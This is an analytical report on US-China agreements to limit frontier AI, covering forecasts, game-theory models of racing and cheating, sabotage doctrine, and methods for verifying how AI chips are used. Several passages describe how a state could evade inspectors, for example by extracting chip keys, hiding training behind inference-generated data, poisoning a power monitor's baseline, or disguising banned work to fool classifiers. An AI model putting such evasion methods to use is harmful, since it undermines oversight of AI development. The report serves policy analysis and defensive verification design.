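### The estimates side by side

| Source | Date of figure | Event | Deadline | Method | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 2026 | Governments carry out Plan A | None | Authors' judgement | 3–15% |
| 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | Plan A or something like it | None | Authors' judgement | 5–20% |
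| Lawfare | August 2026 | Governments carry out Plan A | None | Kokotajlo's judgement | 18% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 144 forecasters | 9% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | Crowd forecast | 17% / 25% / 42% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Both sign such a treaty | 2030 / 2035 / 2040 | 26 forecasters | 26% / 40% / 50% |
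| Metaculus | July 2026 | New AI safety organisation with three or more G7 members; China optional | Before 2029 | 86 forecasters | 35% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Both sign an AI treaty, binding or not, that involves hardware-enabled mechanisms | 2030 | Three traders, play money | 34% |
| Manifold | March 2026 | Enforced moratorium on frontier AI; China's consent optional | End of 2033 | Nine traders, play money | 23% |
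| Manifold | March 2026 | Both sign an agreement restricting frontier research to reduce extinction risk | Before 2027 | Play-money market | 6% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Both commit to a shared AI safety benchmark | End of 2027 | Price with no traders; automated forecast | 25%; 7% |
| Orrery | May 2026 | US announces an AI safety channel with China | 22 May 2026 | Real-money market, $7,300 traded | 9% |

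The estimates differ partly because their deadlines differ. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, and a total chance P of happening within T years, its yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The 9 percent chance of an agreement before 2029 and the 42 percent chance of a treaty by 2040 both work out to just under 4 percent a year, and the moratorium to a little over 3 percent. The treaty with hardware-enabled mechanisms is the outlier at roughly 10 percent a year, but that figure is based on only three traders.

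The chance won't stay constant from year to year, but the conversion shows that the forecasts make an enforced moratorium almost as likely in any given year as a treaty that merely monitors AI. It should be much less likely, because a moratorium is a far more drastic step. The possibility of a coercive coalition might partly explain why the forecasts are so close. People may also be giving their general feeling about cooperation on AI, without paying much attention to the rules of the question.

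A forecaster would normally start from how often similar agreements have been reached, but for compute monitoring that depends on which agreements count as similar. The United States and China both accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes monitoring seem possible, but they have never had a treaty that lets each inspect the other's nuclear weapons, which makes it seem unlikely. Forecasters have also had little chance to prove themselves on this subject. Eleven people on Metaculus gave a 1 percent chance to a US-China AI treaty by 2025, and no treaty came, but that was easy to predict.

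Many of the people making these estimates also want an agreement. The AI Futures Project, for example, describes Plan A as what should happen and as "plausible enough to aim for". This gives the group a reason to avoid very low estimates, since few politicians will work for a plan that its own supporters consider hopeless. The group also has a reason to avoid high estimates, because it wants people to see the current course as dangerous. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

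The crowds are probably not neutral either. A blog called Forecasting AI Futures provides the background for Manifold's hardware market, and the Metaculus page that lists both treaty questions is also called Forecasting AI Futures. People who follow pages like these tend to worry about AI already. One user commented "I hope so..." under Manifold's moratorium market.

### Secret projects and stolen models

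The Plan A estimates depend on the judgement, reported in the 80,000 Hours summary, that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. If that judgement is wrong, the estimates should be lower, because a government that expects others to cheat has less reason to sign.

Cheating affects the treaty forecasts much less. If both governments signed a treaty and secretly broke it from the first day, everyone who had predicted a signature would still be right. Covert projects can lower these forecasts only if forecasters think fear of cheating would stop the two sides from signing. The moratorium market's rules also require credible enforcement, but they don't require proof that the enforcement would find a hidden data centre.

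None of the forecasts in the table includes model theft in its terms. Metaculus has a separate question about whether anyone will steal or leak a leading lab's model weights before 2030, but it is not formally linked to the treaty questions. Conditional questions could easily link them. Metaculus posted its 2025 treaty question in two versions, and forecasters gave a treaty a 1 percent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale and 5 percent if it did not. A similar pair could show how much they think a confirmed theft of American model weights, or the discovery of a secret Chinese data centre, would change the chance of a deal.

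## Game-theory models of agreement, cheating and inspection

Game theory is another way to study how cheating affects the chance of a deal. A game theorist writes down what each country gains or loses under every combination of choices, then looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither country would gain by changing only its own choice. This method can show which beliefs a deal depends on and how good the inspections would have to be, but it can't give the probability of a deal, because nobody can measure the gains and losses.

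### Two kinds of race

People who think a deal is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would rather pause together than race together, but each is better off racing no matter what the other does, so both race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a race of this kind, in which each country cares about how its AI compares with its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety falls behind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.)

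In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, a country prefers to race if its rival races but to pause if its rival pauses.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how one game can turn into the other. A country that builds superintelligence either controls it and wins, or loses control of it, which is a disaster for everyone. If both countries build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10, disaster −90 and a joint pause 0. With these invented values, a country can expect the following:

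| Chance of disaster | Both pause | It builds, rival pauses | It pauses, rival builds | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Assurance game |
| 50% | 0 | −40 | −50 | −45 | Assurance game |

The switch comes when the chance of disaster is 10 percent, because the expected gain from winning (0.9 × 10) then equals the expected loss from disaster (0.1 × 90). If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 9 times, the switch would come at 1 percent.

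The switching point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused. But the worse losing would be, the more a country needs to trust its rival before it will pause. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, a country in this example should pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing were three times as bad, it would have to be at least 62 percent sure.

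If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, inspections must make cheating unprofitable, but if it is an assurance game, they only have to make each country confident enough that the other is complying. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the race is an assurance game and that verification could therefore be "far from perfect" and still work. Verification might mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep to the treaty. But racing is an equilibrium in an assurance game too, so two governments that expect each other to race will still do so, even if both would prefer to stop.

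Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses steady or accelerated development, and acceleration by either adds a danger that both share. For example, if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, and finishing first is worth 10 more than finishing second, then accelerating raises its expected payoff by 3 before the danger is subtracted. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 3, and in an assurance game if it lowers it by more.

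In a repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. This can hold an agreement together if steady development is more profitable than acceleration during those rounds. In the example, suppose the danger lowers the temptation to accelerate by 1, leaving a net temptation of 2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, steady development has to earn about 0.2 more per round than acceleration would. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 2 more. A deal is therefore easier while AGI looks distant. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

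Most of these models treat the two countries as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of winning safely. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

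- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

A pause is easier when the winner of the race gains a smaller advantage. If the advantage is 30 percent smaller, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon gives a reason to expect a smaller advantage. He argues that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, so even a country that lost the race would be too dangerous to invade. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on their own beliefs about AGI, which may be quite different from Fearon's.

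A large gap between the countries creates another problem. If the leader is ahead by twice as much as a country can gain by racing, under the same formulas it pauses whatever its rival does. The country behind still races unless catastrophe is nearly four times as bad as winning is good. In *AI 2040*, China is willing to sign because it is behind, but in this model being behind also makes a country likely to cheat. Roussel and colleagues probably make the leader's choice look too easy, because a joint pause in their model still ends with somebody winning safely, usually the leader. A real treaty might last long enough for the leader to lose its advantage.

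### Racing to the Precipice

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which analyzes how careful competing teams would be if no agreement were possible. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

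A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, where *e* is enmity. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

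The table applies the paper's formulas with µ set to 2, so the largest possible difference in ability counts twice as much as giving up all safety.

| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

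More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely. Less intuitively, teams take more risks when they know how they compare, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

However, when ability counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know everything than for each to know only its own ability. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when ability counts for a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

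The result about information is a problem for anyone who, like Marsh, wants to start with transparency, which in this model could make a close race more dangerous. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and they learn only how able their rivals are, not whether a rival is keeping a promise. Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in the 2025 collection. She thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which governments don't know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Armstrong and colleagues can't test this with their model, because its teams never miscalculate.

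### When cheating pays

Suppose now that two countries have signed an agreement, and one of them is thinking about a covert project. Keeping to the agreement is worth C to it. Cheating is worth G if nobody finds out and costs L if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *q*, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − q) × G − q × L

Cheating fails to pay when this is less than C. Rearranged, the condition is:

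q > (G − C) / (G + L)

With the illustrative values C = 4, G = 10 and L = 5, the threshold is (10 − 4) / (10 + 5), or 40 percent. At that threshold, inspectors can miss more than half of covert projects and still deter a government that calculates this way.

Now suppose the country has stolen an advanced model. Its covert project no longer has to start from scratch, so undetected cheating might be worth 20 instead of 10. The threshold rises to (20 − 4) / (20 + 5), or 64 percent. To bring it back to 40 percent, the other parties would have to raise the penalty from 5 to 20, or make compliance worth 10 instead of 4.

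This assumes that the stolen model is useful only to a country that cheats. If the country could get the same 10 points of benefit from the model while complying, and would keep them even if inspectors caught it cheating, the threshold would stay at 40 percent. Theft weakens deterrence only to the extent that a stolen model is worth more inside a covert project than outside one. A later section covers how easily spies can steal models and how much a thief gains.

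*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same condition in a model of a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, the threshold is 32 percent. Meeting only that threshold gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, since its project would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

Inspectors also have to find the project before it succeeds. Gan assumes that discoveries happen at random at a steady average rate, so the chance of detection depends on that rate and the time available. If inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding a project in one period, they have a 64 percent chance over two (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). With the stolen model in the example, inspectors would therefore have to make discoveries twice as fast. They would probably have to be even faster, because a project that starts from a stolen model should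 take less time.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about chips with built-in controls, concentrates on G, comparing agreements by how much the first country to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. Verification that makes a large lead hard to build reduces the reward for cheating, provided nobody has compromised the equipment.

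In Gan's model, the leader punishes a follower that cheats by restarting its own AI development, but it will do so only if racing is better than staying paused. If a race would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as it does along the simulated path on which Gan bases the model, the leader prefers to stay paused. Its threat is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore make an agreement more attractive but also harder to enforce.

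### What inspection exposes

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments so often refuse inspections that could catch cheating. Inspectors who can find a banned weapon may also learn how to attack the base they searched. A deal has to give the monitoring country enough access to detect cheating without making the inspected country easier to defeat, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

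Coe and Vaynman prove that this trade-off is the decisive obstacle in their model. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect access, the monitoring country would notice cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing by signing, and both countries would save the cost of an arms race. Access becomes a problem when it gives the monitoring country such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

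They find the same trade-off in three periods of history:

- Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 war.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
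- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. They agreed to inspections only in rare cases where these would expose little else.

These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the problem matters. But the cases don't show how often the problem prevents a deal, because Coe and Vaynman chose three very different ones to see how widely their theory applies. A broader review of past agreements, published in the national-security outlet War on the Rocks, found that arms control is possible even when relations are tense.

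The worked example can include the harm from exposed secrets. Suppose, again for illustration, that a race with no agreement is worth 1 to each country, and that the inspected country loses 0.5 in exposed secrets for every ten percentage points of detection. It loses this whether or not it cheats, so the detection threshold doesn't change, but the deal becomes less valuable.

| Situation | Detection needed | Cost per ten points | Total cost | Value of complying | Better than racing? |
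|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Stolen model | 64% | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Chips on military sites | 40% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Stolen model, more private inspections | 64% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | Yes |

In the original example, the country would accept a detection rate of up to 60 percent, and 40 percent is enough to deter it from cheating, so a deal is possible at any rate between the two. In the stolen-model case, no rate meets both conditions, even though the inspectors are just as capable. Better privacy would make a deal possible again, which is why engineers are trying to develop checks that reveal less.

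Gan finds a similar limit while counting only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the time a cheat would need to catch up with the paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner, and in the main example this becomes too expensive for both countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

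A deal is harder to reach when the two countries have equal computing power. If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind, a deal needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start, which is too much at Gan's standard cost. Gan has no evidence for how much the two countries value survival and control, so the dates mean little. But the direction of the effect is a problem for Plan A, which holds the ceiling on AI fixed for five years.

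AI chips are a mixed case for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because large data centres are easy to see but the same chips can switch from running a chatbot to intelligence work within hours. In the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance through separate hardware. This would make inspection less intrusive, but it wouldn't limit civilian AI, which many advocates of an agreement consider the main danger.

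In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to records of chip use. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match.

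The records would reveal more than whether a country was complying. From a series of summaries, an analyst could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages would show how reliable a country's computing supply is. Combining the records with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements might show when the next model was due or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Better AI would extract more from the same records, so a government has to consider what a rival that stored them might learn years later.

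Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. His main remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what the inspectors collected and kept. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

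He also doubts that experts can settle how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. In the worked example, the 40 percent threshold follows from three known numbers. Real governments would argue about all three, and an opponent of the deal could always choose a larger G.

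### Sabotage instead of a treaty

A government that can't inspect a rival's AI project might try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace, because no state would try to dominate through AI if it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The rivals would begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres if necessary.

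The idea has reached Washington's policy debate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security wants the United States to prepare for the possibility that China will reach AGI first. His options range from cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, to bombing Chinese data centres.

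Sabotage has a major advantage over a treaty because it needs nobody's consent, but like inspection it fails against a well-hidden project. It also needs a clear trigger, and governments may disagree about whether a training run is an attempt to gain dominance or just work on the next version of a chatbot. Miles Brundage warns in the 2025 collection that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes, perhaps wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

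Mueller adds that the victim of a cyberattack or assassination may not know who was responsible, which makes covert sabotage hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Governments can also protect their data centres or reassure their rivals, for example through transparency or by sharing technology. A compute-monitoring agreement would be one form of reassurance, so the threat of sabotage could be a reason to sign one.

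That depends on whether either country expects to come out ahead. In the worked example, a race without an agreement was worth 1 to each country. If both expected sabotage to ruin their projects, the race might be worth only 0, and they would accept even the deal with a stolen model, worth 0.8 to them. But a country that expected to cripple its rival and escape retaliation might value the race at 3, and would then turn down the original deal, which is worth 2.

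Preparations for sabotage would also make inspections more dangerous, because a country could use a list of its rival's data centres to choose targets. Plan A proposes turning this vulnerability into an advantage by placing each country's new data centres within the other's reach. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that most governments would refuse such an arrangement.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a less aggressive strategy, in which the United States would make itself harder to harm with AI, whoever develops AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this worked, losing the race would be less frightening, and a pause would require less trust. But a country that felt safe without an agreement would also have less reason to negotiate one.

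### What the models leave out

All the models of a race between states treat each country as one person who weighs gains and losses. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, since an American government has to win elections every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer future. A president might sign an agreement that the next one considers worthless. Leaders also have personal interests. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that superintelligence could save a leader from ageing and death, which would make winning worth more to them than to the country.

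Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their AI companies. In practice, a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, and the penalty in the deterrence condition would then fall on people who hadn't made the decision to cheat. In China, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution to protect local industry until the central government sent its own inspectors, and local officials might protect an AI company in the same way. Companies can also make an agreement easier. Vaynman and Volpe think many companies would accept common standards to gain access to government contracts and valuable markets.

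The largest omission is uncertainty about the danger. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of the risks, and Roussel and colleagues assume both know how much harm a catastrophe would do. Suppose instead that, in the example with a disaster payoff of −90, China puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent and the United States puts it at 5 percent. China is then in an assurance game and would pause if it were at least 26 percent sure that the United States would too. The United States is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever China did. Its promise to pause would be worth little without inspections strict enough to deter it from cheating, so the amount of access both countries must accept depends on the less worried one.

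## How AI chips could be tracked and their use checked

The models in the previous section assume a given chance of detection. In practice, that chance depends on which buildings inspectors may enter and what equipment they can install there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides inspectors' work into confirming that declared uses of compute are genuine and ruling out undeclared ones. Undeclared use could take place at a secret site, or on chips listed as idle by staff in a data centre that inspectors visit every month. Baker and colleagues based this scheme on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and did not test the methods. They consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months.

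Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regulators within one country would face the same two problems. Lifland wants AI companies to report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and wants outside auditors to check the reports. A company could evade almost any rule, even one that doesn't mention compute, by misleading auditors about the chips they can see or by doing the banned work on chips they can't see. Much of the equipment needed to verify a treaty could therefore be used first in domestic audits.

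### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips is more promising than searching for hidden data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction hold AI chips. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, so a banned run may not need any building large enough to attract attention. But the most advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

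Inspectors with access to those factories could count new AI chips by recording the serial number of each one that leaves. To learn who has them, they would need sales records and a registry that owners update whenever a chip changes owner. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that a registry was highly feasible and would take less than a year to set up.

Older chips are harder to trace because nobody kept a central record of them. If existing records were wrong about 1 percent of the roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025, inspectors would have to account for about 200,000 chips. Some would be broken or scrapped, but inspectors couldn't tell from the paperwork whether the rest were in a secret data centre.

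Each government then declares where its chips are, and inspectors visit to count them. The inspectors can check a random sample from a site's list instead of every chip. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 300 will include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). That holds whether the site has 30,000 chips or a million. But sampling works only if the staff can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose, and if nobody can move chips between sites to be counted twice. This is why Scher and Thiergart also want cameras and controls on what enters and leaves each site.

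*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection is a little less established, and intrusive mainly while technicians set it up. A newer idea is to ask an owner, at short notice, to send back particular chips, which will be difficult for an owner who has secretly sold them abroad. The paper is about American export controls, but it suggests that enforcing them would be a good trial of methods a treaty might need later.

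Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to travel both ways, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* stresses that this lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without letting anyone else spy on them. Inspectors don't enter the building or learn what the chip is doing.

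The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another device, which can then answer for a chip that is somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 contains such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret if a determined state had the chip. In November 2024, they estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. They thought a separate security processor, sealed in a case with an existing chip, could be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. The chip would destroy itself if anyone opened the case.

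### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre can break the agreement even when every declared chip is in place, because chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a new model. Inspectors therefore have to account for how the chips' time is spent. The data centre keeps a log of its work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the unverified hours must be too few for a serious violation.

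How much chip use inspectors have to verify depends on the treaty's limit on computation. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 99 percent of those hours, the other 72,000 could supply about 5 × 10^23 operations at peak speed. At that rate, the unverified hours would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty in two months. Reaching a limit of 10^27 operations would take about 160 years.

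The most direct way to verify an entry is to run the work again and compare the results. If 1 percent of entries are false, re-running 300 at random will expose at least one about 95 percent of the time. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs. Engineers have to control these differences, or a cheat could blame a mismatch on them.

To re-run a computation, inspectors need a reliable record of what went into the chips and what came out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that sits on a cluster's network cables and captures all the traffic. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the record matches the declared work and whether that work is legal.

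Measuring the electric current a chip draws is a less revealing way to check its use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a wire coil to record the current flowing into a GPU, the most common type of AI chip, for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (sitting idle or running an existing AI model) and treated anything that didn't fit as suspicious, so the system needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the system caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

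The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, and inspectors might reasonably ignore an alarm from a single chip, since large training runs use thousands of chips together. Even so, the result may not carry over to a whole data centre.

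A more serious problem is that the system first needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss it later. Scher and Thiergart had expected this kind of problem. They thought it would be hard to tell from power use what a hostile state's chips were doing, but easier if inspectors could briefly see the code and so know what they were recording.

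Inspectors could also make training impractical, instead of trying to recognise it, by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates to its weights several times a minute. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, an update is a terabyte. If a group of chips could send out only 10 megabytes a second, one update would take about 28 hours, but the same connection could carry thousands of written answers every second. Scher and Thiergart consider such bandwidth limits especially promising because they need physical access but no access to code. They imagine groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else.

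Researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer and smaller updates, so the limits would slow a cheater down by less than this calculation suggests. Scher and Thiergart's general standard for verification is that it should make a banned training run at least 100 times slower, even for a state that spends billions of dollars evading it.

These methods are easier to apply to a complete ban on training than to a limit on it. Under a ban, inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are running approved models. If some training is legal, they have to establish how large each run is and whether it follows the rules. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls this arguably more demanding. Checks that allow only inference, the first stage of *AI 2040*, could support a coordinated pause, but Lui warns against putting most of the effort into them.

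Even under a complete ban, a state could disguise what it uses monitored chips for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a state with a small secret data centre would still want to use monitored chips, because they provide most of the compute. For example, it might have a permitted model write millions of answers on monitored chips, which would look like ordinary chatbot use to inspectors, then train a new model on those answers in secret. A state might also disguise banned work to fool the software that classifies it, much as users trick chatbots into answering forbidden questions.

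Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people and need no equipment in the data centre: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. These could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff whom a government had chosen for their discretion.

### Proving compliance without revealing the model

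Re-running a company's work could expose its models, its methods and its customers' conversations. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that governments would refuse to allow this wherever the secrets mattered to their security. Engineers are therefore trying to let inspectors learn whether a declaration is true without seeing the material behind it. A typical design works like this:

1. The data centre makes a digital fingerprint of every model, program and traffic record, and gives the inspectors only the fingerprints. Each is a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the file.
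2. The inspectors choose some of the work at random.
3. A small, sealed cluster loads the files for that work, checks them against the fingerprints and runs the work again.
4. The inspectors learn whether the results match, and nothing else.

The data centre can't swap in innocent files once it knows what the inspectors have chosen, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But both sides have to trust the sealed cluster. Its host worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to always report a match.

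Two states could build a verification system together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme with simple verification devices in each data centre and a separate data centre that both states have examined and accept. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. This design uses existing components and relies on guards and inspections to make sure that nobody has changed the wiring.

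A match shows that the work ran as declared. Someone still has to decide whether the declared program is legal, which is difficult if inspectors can't read it and its authors have disguised it. One option is to approve a list of programs and models in advance and treat everything else as a violation. That suits a ban on new training much better than an agreement that lets companies keep developing new methods.

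Cryptography might remove the need for a shared machine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that the model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

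Proving every response this way would be far too expensive, but inspectors could ask for proof of a random sample. Proving one response in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. A harder problem is that each proof covers only one response. A company could prove where all of its chatbot's answers came from while using other chips to train a different model, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips' time.

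AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would need less of this secrecy than most proposals because companies would already publish their training methods. The parties would still have to protect the weights and users' private data.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how these tools could be written into a legal text. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council. Each could run its own checks on the other, which matters because neither is likely to rely on an international body alone.

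The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. The ban would have covered some well-known models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

Under the proposed agreement, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would move larger collections into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, according to the paper, because each government would assume the other was not declaring all its chips.

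Sixteen H100s would need about a year at peak speed to perform 10^24 operations, and roughly two years at half that speed, which is more realistic. A legal, unmonitored cluster of this size is therefore a very slow way to break the ban. At peak speed, however, it could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in less than four days, so the rule requiring approval for medium-sized runs depends on owners' honesty and on people reporting violations.

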